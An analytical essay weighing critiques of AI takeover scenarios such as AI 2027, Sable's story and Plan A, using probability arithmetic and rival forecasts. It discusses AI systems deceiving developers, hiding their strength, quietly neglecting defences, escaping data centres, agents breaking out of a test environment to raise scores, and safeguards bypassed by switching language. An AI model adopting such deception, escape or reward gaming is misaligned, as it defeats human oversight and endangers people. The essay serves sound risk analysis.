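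Exponential growth could close the hundredfold gap fairly soon. That would take about seven doublings, or 28 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. If the gap stayed the same size, AI 2027 would be a little over two years early. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's time horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the scenario implied. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

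Naam has good evidence against reading METR's chart as a description of office work, but weaker evidence about how fast AI itself is improving, because employees choose which tasks to give it. As AI gets better, people tend to give it harder and vaguer tasks, so the success rate for tasks of a given length could stay almost flat even if the AI had improved a lot. Four months is also a short time to measure a trend.

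His figures and METR's can both be right. A researcher who hands an AI dozens of short tasks a day may work much faster even if it can rarely finish a long project alone, and METR found that AI was contributing to Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. In AI 2027, however, AI systems run the research themselves by September 2027. The dispute is now largely about whether steady improvement in assistants will produce systems that can work alone, and how soon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

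### Pace, but not motives

AI 2027 tells a story that continues to 2030, and less than two years of it can be checked so far. That period tests the pace of progress and the early events, most of which happened roughly as described. Lifland and Kokotajlo found the account of mid-2025 broadly right. OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip, much like the story's burrito order, and the agent struggled to find users, as the scenario had predicted. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year within a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the scenario was less accurate in predicting that people would give agents instructions through office chat programs.

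AI 2027's predictions about revenue, data centres and test scores don't test whether AI systems would develop hostile aims. Barnett and colleagues, who expect training to produce mostly the behaviour developers want, could have accepted all of these predictions without changing their minds about takeover. The scenario departs from their view in the second half of 2027, when Agent-4 acquires aims of its own and starts to plan for its successor.

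Harms made a prediction closer to this part of the story. He expected that by August 2027 several AI agents would have tried to escape from their data centres or lied to their operators, and that only alignment researchers would care. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, a year earlier, and many people outside alignment research cared. But those agents were trying to get a better score, so the incident supports his expectation of unruly AI more than the scenario's account of an AI with long-term plans.

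The later plot also has problems that evidence about pace can't resolve. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 does nothing when people catch it in the slowdown ending, even though it knows their techniques and could see the discovery coming. Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection, but answered that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out, or that an escape might have been too risky. He added that readers who find this unconvincing have a reason to doubt the slowdown ending, since the race ending describes an AI system winning the political struggle. Harms already regards the race ending as the only realistic one.

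The AI 2027 team noticed early on that public arguments about the scenario tend to test only its speed. After inviting sceptics to propose bets, the team complained that most offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if there were one. A bet on whether the AI systems would then deceive their developers would test the part of the scenario that matters most for takeover. However, the two bets the team had confirmed by then were about the arrival of superhuman programmers and the scenario's overall accuracy.

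## Can a detail be wrong and the core claim still stand?

Readers of AI 2027 have disputed its dates, its growth curves and its account of Agent-4's maneuvering inside the company. Some of these objections, if they are right, weaken the core claim about takeover, while others only require a different story. The test is how probable the core claim would be if the disputed detail were false. For someone who gave the claim a probability of 20 percent, the detail is replaceable if that probability would fall to 19 percent, and essential if it would fall to 2 percent.

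Write D for the detail and C for the core claim. However much D helps, C can't be more than certain when D is true, so

P(D) ≥ (P(C) − P(C | not D)) / (1 − P(C | not D)).

If the core claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, but only a 2 percent chance if a detail is wrong, then the probability of that detail must be at least 0.18/0.98, or about 18 percent. So nobody can consistently give the core claim 20 percent, treat the detail as essential to it, and dismiss the detail as a wild guess. Similar arithmetic shows that disproving a detail the writer already considered very unlikely should barely change his estimate of the core claim. If he thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the breakthrough comes in the month he chose, learning that it won't can lower his estimate from 20 percent to no less than about 19.2 percent.

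The reason a detail is false also matters. Suppose the insolvent firm's main customer does not leave in March. The firm is still in trouble if the customer has only put off the decision until May, but it may no longer be insolvent if the customer has signed a five-year contract. So the test has to assume that the detail is false for the reason the critic gives, since that reason may affect other pathways too.

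A detail can also be essential to a scenario but not to the core claim. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a commentary on the scenario, lists core disagreements separately from minor ones. The author doubts that Agent-2 could copy itself to other servers without their administrators noticing, but thinks this hardly affects the scenario. One core disagreement is about speed, and the author would delay by decades the scene in which most of OpenBrain's staff become useless. That change would break the scenario but not the core claim, which has no date. Another core disagreement is about whether AI would become vastly smarter than humans or only slightly smarter and much faster. This affects the core claim, because people would have a better chance against the weaker AI.

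The same reader points out that the AI in the race ending did not need to kill anyone. It could have destroyed the weapons that threatened it, talked people into leaving the most valuable land, and then ignored them. Humanity would have survived but lost control of its future, so a takeover does not require the biological attack.

### Sable's overnight jump

The detail that reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputed most is how suddenly Sable becomes dangerous. Galvanic's engineers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new technique, parallel scaling, that makes it more capable the more chips it runs on. During that run, Sable works out how to get around its training and escape. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they tried to show that Sable had many options and that the story follows one of them arbitrarily. That defense covers only what Sable does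 after its sudden gain in capability.

Scott Alexander thinks parallel scaling is a plot device. Without it, he would expect many competing AI systems to improve over several years. If Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a leap likely, he argues, it is their main disagreement with more moderate people and they should defend it. If they don't, it tilts the story in their favour. He also finds the plot too dramatic, and prefers stories like AI 2027, which he helped write, in which companies gradually hand the economy over to AI because it makes money. His alternative also ends in a takeover, which suggests that a takeover story doesn't need the leap.

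In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier thinks the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on AI improving explosively. They write that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, so engineers can't learn from their mistakes. Collier replies that this is true only if existing AI systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. If AI improves gradually, she argues, developers get many attempts. Yet the book explains why AI might improve explosively in two sentences of its introduction. In an earlier version of the review, quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she called that idea "load-bearing for everything that follows". Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

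Clara Collier later withdrew her strongest wording. In an online discussion, she said the case for doom may be plausible without a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, but she did not see how it could be certain. She would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

A defender of the book denied that Sable's leap is very sharp. The defender argued that earlier models had already had thoughts about avoiding retraining, and that the story relies on three technical advances of the size a new generation of models often brings. Collier said this made Yudkowsky and Soares's position inconsistent, because if Sable only does more intensely what earlier models did, studying those models should help people contain it. The defender answered that safeguards have often failed in new conditions. Chatbots trained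 in English to refuse dangerous requests, for example, sometimes complied when users made the same requests in Portuguese. Collier replied that many other safeguards had worked.

There may be a middle position. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that an AI system's intelligence can rise steadily while its chance of outwitting people rises abruptly. In chess, for example, computers gained about 50 rating points a year, but a grandmaster who expected to win 90 percent of his games against them in 2000 would lose 90 percent ten years later.

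Those figures don't quite fit together. Under the rating formula, an expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of about 380 points, and 10 percent means a deficit of the same size. At 50 points a year, going from one to the other takes about 15 years. The grandmaster's score would fall to 68 percent after five years and to 50 percent after seven and a half, so anyone tracking the results would notice the trend before the grandmaster fell behind. At 500 points a year, the same change would take 18 months. Steady progress can therefore bring sudden danger if it is fast compared with the time people need to notice and respond. People could also keep playing chess computers after losing to them, but they might not get practice games against an AI whose goal was to take over, and it could hide how strong it was.

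Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds no good reason in the book to expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI that could kill everyone. He also objects that the society around Sable has not adapted to AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI laws. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus thinks a society that had already lived through job losses, deepfake scams and autonomous weapons would be more alert. He sees Sable's obstacles as places to stop it. For instance, companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful model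 writes.

The story could do without any one of these oversights, because Sable could have been more careful if one agency had been more suspicious. But it works only if people miss every warning until it is too late, and Kraus gives reasons to doubt that they would.

Whether the jump can be replaced depends on how strong a claim the story has to support. Yudkowsky and Soares have sketched an opening with no breakthrough, and the race ending of AI 2027 reaches extinction through a gradual handover. A reader might be 95 percent sure that superintelligence would take over, but only 60 percent sure if there is no jump. Without the jump, that reader could still conclude that it would probably take over, but could no longer be nearly certain. The policy advice depends on the jump too. Collier points out that the strict chip controls Yudkowsky and Soares want rest on specific beliefs, such as the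 belief that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. If progress is gradual, learning from each generation of models is a serious alternative to a ban.

### Superhuman attack, ordinary defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only one side in the scenario gets better tools, an objection that doesn't depend on the dates. In the race ending, the leading AI gains godlike economic and destructive powers by 2030, while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet an infographic in the same scenario shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

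He applies this to three means of attack. For biological weapons, he guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Without protections, each patient with a disease as contagious as measles might infect 15 others. With all three protections, each would infect fewer than one, and the disease would die out. Multiplying the protections' effects assumes that nearly everyone has all three. Without the quick warnings, the other two would cut transmission only sixfold, and each patient would still infect 2.5 others.

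Against cyberattacks, Vitalik expects defenders to use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it. AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and he says that if they can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be weaker than the story supposes. Against persuasion, he wants people to have a personal AI that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. He doesn't predict an easy human victory, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

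Vitalik's defence works only if local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, the AI cannot disable every country's defences at once, and it does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly rival superintelligence could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, and he suspects that a real takeover would be messier than the story, which the team had to keep short. But he doesn't expect such a rival to exist. He thinks the first superintelligences would all be misaligned, meaning they would have aims their makers didn't intend, and that they would use their lead to buy up, outcompete or undermine other companies. The AI systems planning the takeover would then also be the ones providing the defences, and they could quietly neglect the defences that mattered.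 Even if France secured its power grid against hacking, it would still face robot armies built by the two largest economies in the world.

Kokotajlo's concession shows that the ending depends on the absence of a capable friendly AI. Someone might put the chance of a takeover at 60 percent without such an AI and 5 percent with one. Her overall estimate would then depend almost entirely on whether she expects one to exist, and hardly at all on the choice of weapon.

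Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubts this will happen because he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a commenter, thought even a six-month lag would be fine for the defenders, since factories and robots take years to roll out. He also suggested that OpenBrain could catch an AI that holds back defences by asking human experts for their fifty best ideas, asking the AI for its own fifty, and getting suspicious if the AI missed a good one.

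Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on what such a gap meant. He argued that most of the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, but people can't tell whether the company is acting badly or just has different priorities. He expected OpenBrain's staff to have the same trouble with their AI. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company has far more influence over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a united and suspicious staff would be a different situation, but in his story the leadership trusts the AI.

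Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time, no matter who could build them. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. That is a fair question about how societies behave, though a threat to everyone's life might attract more effort than harm to a small number of chatbot users.

Abram Demski raised a problem that connects Vitalik's objection to the core claim. Even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies, they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. If present methods produce hostile superintelligence, every company that uses them will build a hostile system, and more competition will only increase the number of hostile systems. Vitalik therefore also has to assume that either some of these systems would be trustworthy or the hostile ones would obstruct each other.

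Finnveden expected hostile AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with humans instead. One AI could inform on the others for a reward, and humans have courts and laws that make their promises more believable. Finnveden doubted people would offer enough, and Thane Ruthenis thought any bargain would be worthless because humans couldn't enforce it. None of them had evidence about how such systems would bargain, so both sides were guessing about this part of the ending.

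Vitalik and Kokotajlo agree about more than their exchange suggests. Both want to slow AI down, and both worry about the common assumption that one dominant AI project has to win the race. Vitalik's reason, which follows from his critique, is that nobody else would be strong enough to resist the dominant AI if it turned out to be hostile.

### When has the critic missed the point?

Cody Albert, another commenter on the exchange, wrote that it doesn't matter how a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He said AI 2027 uses a biological attack because it is easy to imagine, and that naming the most likely method would require thinking like a superintelligence. Critics who show that one method would fail often get this answer.

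It is fair when there are real substitutes. Suppose there are ten independent pathways to a takeover, each with a 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

A critic who refutes one of them leaves nine, and the total falls only to 61 percent.

If all ten pathways need the same step, such as the AI acting for months without anybody noticing, and that step has a 10 percent chance, then the total chance can't exceed 10 percent, however many pathways there are. In every row of the table below, each pathway has the same 10 percent chance overall.

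| Chance of the shared step | Chance that each pathway works after that step | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no obstacle) | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

A reader can't tell from a list of ten plausible stories alone whether an objection to one of them applies to them all. The defender may assume that it rules out only one method, while the critic has found a reason to believe that it rules out every method. In that case, replying that the AI "would use another method" doesn't answer the objection.

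The figure of 65 percent also assumes that one failed attempt doesn't reduce the chances of the others. If the ten pathways are plans that a single AI could try in turn, and each failure gives people an even chance of stopping it for good, the total falls to 18 percent. This supports Vitalik's point about deterrence, because an AI with ten plans that will each probably fail has a strong reason not to start. It might wait for a better plan, but waiting gives people more time to discover its intentions.

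Collier says the biologists she has spoken to doubt that an AI could do the biology in these stories without many slow rounds of real experiments. Replacing the disease with molecular machines doesn't answer this objection, because inventing those would probably need slow experiments too. A defender can answer it with a story in which companies and governments hand over control because AI is useful, since that needs no new biology.

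Vitalik goes through three methods one at a time but makes the same objection to each, that the defenders would have advanced AI as well. One of Demski's replies, that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of, doesn't address this objection. His other reply addresses it by saying that in the scenario all the best AI systems are on the same side.

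Another commenter, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that arguments about mechanisms are really about how much smarter than humans the AI would be. Someone who imagines an AI slightly better than the best human experts expects many obstacles to stop it, while someone who imagines a far more intelligent one expects none of them to. They could discuss many methods without noticing this difference, which would explain why such arguments so rarely end.

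Critics also have to be careful with steps that scenarios share. Sable and Agent-4 both depend on secrecy, but in Critch's story about companies that automate until they no longer need people, no AI has to hide anything. A critic can choose a broader step that every pathway does need, such as people failing to stop the process while they still can. But that step nearly restates the core claim, so the critic has to argue for its probability and can't just assign it 10 percent and multiply.

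### Asking the sceptic for a story

Defenders of takeover stories often ask their critics for the same level of detail. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story, and Kokotajlo gave Vitalik an outline for one. It would have a page on defences that people can start building now, a page on the point where events diverge from AI 2027, and up to three pages on events until about 2035. The last part would show either how the misaligned systems fail to take over even though political and corporate leaders trust them, or why the leaders never come to trust them.

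Kokotajlo predicted that Vitalik would have trouble writing a dated story. To include an AI adviser that resists the leading AI's persuasion, for example, Vitalik would have to say who builds it. Perhaps nobody would be able to before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be working against whoever tried. This is the best reason to demand a dated story, because its writer has to say whether anyone would finish the defences in time, while an essayist can just list them.

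One reader, shanzson, took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. Kokotajlo had agreed with Vitalik in July 2025 that slower progress would leave more room for defences, and shanzson adds public alarm to the extra time. In shanzson's scenario, 2028 is the year a household robot kills its owner, military drones hit the wrong target, and American lawmakers impose safety tests. A struggling AI company then secretly releases an engineered virus to hurt its competitors. In 2029 a new president takes control of OpenBrain's models, and China agrees to a pause in return for drugs and vaccines, which gives humanity at least five more years.

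A critic in the comments found the story somewhat plausible until its events reached early 2028. The critic wrote that a misaligned AI isn't a cartoon villain and has no reason to murder people in their homes, since that would only get it shut down. In the critic's view, misaligned robots would do their jobs well until they expected to win. shanzson answered that hackers or careless owners could corrupt a robot, and that even a superintelligence can make mistakes.

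shanzson's story depends on public accidents, because without them nobody regulates anything. The break-ins of 2026 give some support for such accidents, but the agents involved were far weaker than Agent-4, and the critic's objection concerns systems smart enough to wait. Even this optimistic story includes a deadly pandemic and ends with a truce that may not last.

One unconvincing story of success is weak evidence that good outcomes are unlikely, because the conjunction rule applies to these stories too, and a pessimist can always find a doubtful step in one. The assumptions the writer has to accept also matter. Someone who thinks that present training methods mostly work would write a dull story in which the AI does what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that AI unrealistically easy to align, but that is the point in dispute, so the story can't resolve it. Vitalik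 accepted many of AI 2027's assumptions for the sake of argument, and he shouldn't have to defend a future built on assumptions he doubts.

Pessimists can write hopeful stories too. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed one in which the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. The hosts describe it as a way to test a policy by working out in detail how it would operate. Such a story can show that success is conceivable and what it would require, but not that governments would agree to it.

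Both sides need to support their claims, and more confident claims need more support. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI. That leaves half a percent for all other futures combined. A sceptic could refute this estimate by showing that one broad kind of good outcome has a 5 percent chance, without knowing the dates or the companies involved. Showing that one broad kind of takeover has a 5 percent chance would likewise refute someone who says the risk is below 1 percent.

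People often change the strength of their claim in the middle of an argument. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book by arguing that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident in everything the optimistic view requires, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. The philosopher Will MacAskill answered that the book had not argued for a 10 percent chance, that he had not argued against one, and that he too wanted to slow AI development. A 10 percent chance of ruin may well justify slowing down, and it is much easier to defend than the claim in the book's title.

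## What ways out of the dilemma have been tried?

One story can't establish how likely a takeover is, so several groups have changed how they use stories. Some test a whole class of pathways at once or compare two forecasts. Others use a story to test whether a plan would work, rather than to predict what will happen.

### Testing a class of pathways

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started out sceptical of both AI doom and the percentages forecasters attach to it.

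Vermeer and his colleagues hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One good scenario would refute this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

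The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI controlled every nuclear weapon. It could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate, extreme warming of the planet, but thought either would be immensely hard to bring about and neither could happen by accident.

The nuclear result illustrates this method well. Finding a flaw in one story about missiles doesn't refute the others, but the number of warheads in the world and the spread of its population limit what can happen in all of them. An argument from such limits needs no dates or characters, so it avoids the added details that make a story less probable. New physical evidence could still prove it wrong.

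Vermeer's team also listed four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- people who help it and hide what it is doing
- the ability to carry on after society collapses

If all four are necessary, extinction can't be more probable than the least probable of them. But it's doubtful that the first is necessary. Sable, for example, wipes out humanity only as a side effect. The list fits the kinds of deliberate attack the team chose to study, and ruling those out doesn't rule out pathways that nobody thought of.

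Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* raises another objection, that an AI already in control would not have to hurry because it could have billions of years to carry out any plan. This is a fair criticism of a study about extinction, but it assumes a successful takeover, which is the part most sceptics doubt. RAND's findings have little bearing on whether a takeover could succeed, since a takeover need not kill anyone.

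Vermeer does not want to halt AI development, because people would lose its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Most of these measures meet Dubber and Lazar's demand for practical guidance without specifying a pathway. Each blocks a class of pathways, so an official can adopt it without knowing which AI would attack, or whether the attacker would be an AI.

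### Writing a rival forecast

Two detailed forecasts written at about the same time are easier to judge than one alone. Both are bound to be wrong somewhere, but readers can compare which is less wrong without working out the probability of either forecast as a whole. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening by a certain date and a rival gives it 10 percent. A reader who trusted them equally should favor the first by 6 to 1 if the event happens by then, and the second by a little over 2 to 1 if it doesn't.

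Several readers of AI 2027 wrote alternatives, including Yitzi's slower scenario and shanzson's more hopeful one. Lunt listed predictions for the end of 2027 without connecting them in a plot. Lunt expected language models to reach a plateau, on the theory that they are good at "shallow thinking" (recall and step-by-step processing) but terrible at "deep thinking", in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections.

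| Question | AI 2027 | Lunt, for the end of 2027 | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up its own development? | Algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and 3 times as fast in January 2027 | Not meaningfully | METR: progress at Anthropic 1.9 times as fast, probably mostly because of AI, but with wide uncertainty |
| Can AI make important scientific breakthroughs? | AI surpasses humans at everything during 2027 | Only by accident | Christiano: AI did more for mathematics in October than the previous decade had |
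| Do the best models reason in a form people can't read? | From March 2027 | No, they still reason in text | Not yet due |
| Can developers make a game of 2025 quality in one month? | By July 2027 | No | Not yet due |

The evidence so far favours AI 2027. The mathematics is the strongest evidence against Lunt, because finding new proofs looks like a clear case of deep thinking. If Christiano is right, Lunt's theory is in doubt, as well as his timing. Lunt also predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027, which has been hard to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

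Lunt's criticism of how AI 2027 got its numbers holds up better. In one step of its forecast, AI 2027 estimated that humans would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best researchers to one that is far better. It then assumed that AI would make the work go 25 times faster, which cuts the time to about nine months. Lunt asked why the starting figure should be 19 years and not one month or a thousand years, and concluded that such figures were based on intuition, despite the mathematics applied to them. Lunt's own list is also guesswork, as Lunt admits. A contest between forecasts is a reasonable response, because guesses can be scored however they were made.

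But this contest can't test the core claim, because Lunt more or less accepts it. Lunt expects AI to become a major problem eventually, and one of the predictions on the list is that people will still have no idea how to align it safely. A test would need a rival scenario that matches AI 2027 on how capable AI becomes but differs on what it then does. shanzson's scenario comes closer, but its important events don't begin until 2028.

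### Putting a plan through a story

In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed another use for stories, testing policy recommendations. It suggests that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether anyone in the story is passing up an obvious chance to serve their own interests. If they can't write such a scenario, something is probably wrong with the policy, though a policy that passes the test may still be bad.

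The team describes six weaknesses that this can expose:

- **Empty appeals to agreed values.** Someone calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI but has no idea what that would involve.
- **Bad analogies.** Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but AGI might also be able to do the jobs they retrain for.
- **Unexamined consequences.** A politician wants to beat China to AGI. Gwern asks what the United States would actually do with its lead during the year before China caught up.
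- **Optimistic assumptions.** Countries sign a treaty, and none of them looks for a way out of it.
- **Inconsistencies.** One part of the plan depends on something that another part leaves out.
- **Missing the main problem.** The policy works, but the disaster has a different cause.

The team found an inconsistency in its next project, a story in which it wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI surpassed the best human programmers. It realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and also changed its real policy priorities. The finding was useful even if the story never comes true, since a pause would need verification in many futures.

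The obvious objection is that a critic can make any policy fail by choosing the right story. To show the sixth weakness, the team puts a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause into AI 2027, where it makes no difference to OpenBrain's decision about Agent-4. But the team chose that plot. Suppose the law would prevent a disaster in one future out of twenty and do nothing in the others. It would fail in almost any story, but it might still be well worth having.

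The team answers that a defender can offer a different story, such as one in which criminals misuse AI and the courts still work. The two sides can then argue about which future is more likely. The team adds that supporters of a modest policy should ask how far they had to depart from their usual expectations before the policy mattered. Both suggestions are sensible, but they bring back the question of how probable a story is.

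The team admits that scenarios have other drawbacks. They do not show which details are essential or how confident the writer is. It would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot. Writing an event out in detail also makes it easier to imagine, so the writer may start to believe in it. The team therefore recommends policies that would work in many different futures.

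One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal doubted that leaders follow their incentives at all, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The reply in the comments was that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its writer explains why to expect it. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them, and who obeys without being forced. The reader argued that a story about a pause tests nothing if nobody has the authority to order one.

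### A recommendation with dates

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published the team's own plan, Plan A, in *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. They stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it assumes the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

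In the plot, as Hamamoto (2026) summarises it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training runs stop for a year. By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. Development then resumes in the open and pauses again for alignment research in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts. In 2040 people begin to hand over control to AI systems they have good reason to trust. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that the economy would still roughly double every year during this slowdown.

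Alexander gives reasons not to wait much longer than that. Treaties break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lost force in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also hide a small share of its chips and use them to build a dangerous AI, which the team estimates would take more than a decade.

The plan centers on what its authors call a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), which many critics find implausible. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the complaints that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called the plan "a work of fantasy", arguing that a government that makes only good decisions is so unlikely that smaller problems hardly matter.

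Alexander argues that China has reason to agree to an enforced tie, because it is losing the race and its leaders share many American fears about AI. But the same argument makes American consent harder to explain, since the country in the lead gives up the most in a tie. The story handles this by assuming that the American government is wise.

The authors don't claim that governments will probably follow their advice. Hamamoto reports estimates from a supplement to the plan, in which five authors estimated the chance that each plan happens, and Lifland estimated how likely each is to prevent an AI takeover if somebody tries it from early 2029.

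| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover if tried |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

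A low figure in the middle column would count against a forecast, but it doesn't refute a recommendation. A doctor can sensibly advise patients to stop smoking even if only one in ten does, because the advice is wrong only if stopping wouldn't help. Likewise, the recommendation of Plan A depends on the 72 percent figure, which is a prediction about what would happen if governments adopted it. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

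The chance of adoption still matters to anyone deciding what to campaign for. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from plan D to plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points, compared with 0.2 points for moving it from plan D to plan C+. So a campaign for domestic regulation (C+) would do more good than one for plan A if it could shift about two and a half times as much probability.

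Kokotajlo now partly accepts the case for starting with domestic regulation. In August he told Lawfare that he might regret writing a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would be easier to get than such a deal, and would make one more likely. He was encouraged that, after publication, a thousand AI company employees had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI down and coordinate this with other governments.

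### Does a hopeful story escape?

Hopeful scenarios face both objections too. Zvi quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who first thought Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right, then decided that this was because the problem is hard and that the plan was still the best available. Zvi adds that some unlikely things always happen, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. That is true of a forecast, but a plan needs particular unlikely things to happen, such as China signing an agreement.

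Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the scenario, recommended removing the dates because readers would fixate on the year 2040 and miss the valuable details. Zvi replied that critics would then complain, rightly, that there were no dates. Neither option could satisfy both kinds of reader. The year in the title is also less important than it looks. Alexander says that the leap to superintelligence follows the handover so quickly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it.

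Ngo also complained that in Plan A it is hard to distinguish what the authors want from what they included for realism, a problem that a forecast doesn't have. For example, he would prefer a much slower handover to AI than the story's, which happens in 2040. Readers can't tell from the story whether the authors consider that date ideal or only the best they could hope for. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two, but most people who hear about the plan won't read it.

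The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. He sees a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. A better account of chip inspections won't persuade someone who doubts there is anything to slow down. But Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to stop altogether.

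### Several futures and no favourite

Another method is scenario planning, which businesses and armed forces have long used. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes it as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures when nobody can predict which will happen. Planners usually choose futures that differ as much as possible and don't assign them probabilities. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, presents five, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can look for policies that work in all of them. CFG compares such sets of scenarios to the oil company Shell's energy scenarios and climate scientists' pathways, and notes that Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is unusual because it follows a single future.

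This largely avoids the charge of improbability, since nobody claims that any of the five will come true. It also helps planners reject a policy that does worse than another in every future. But it often can't help them choose between the rest. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would save $20 billion if there is an intelligence explosion, but nothing otherwise. It is worth buying only if the chance of an explosion is above 10 percent, which planners can't judge from scenarios without probabilities.

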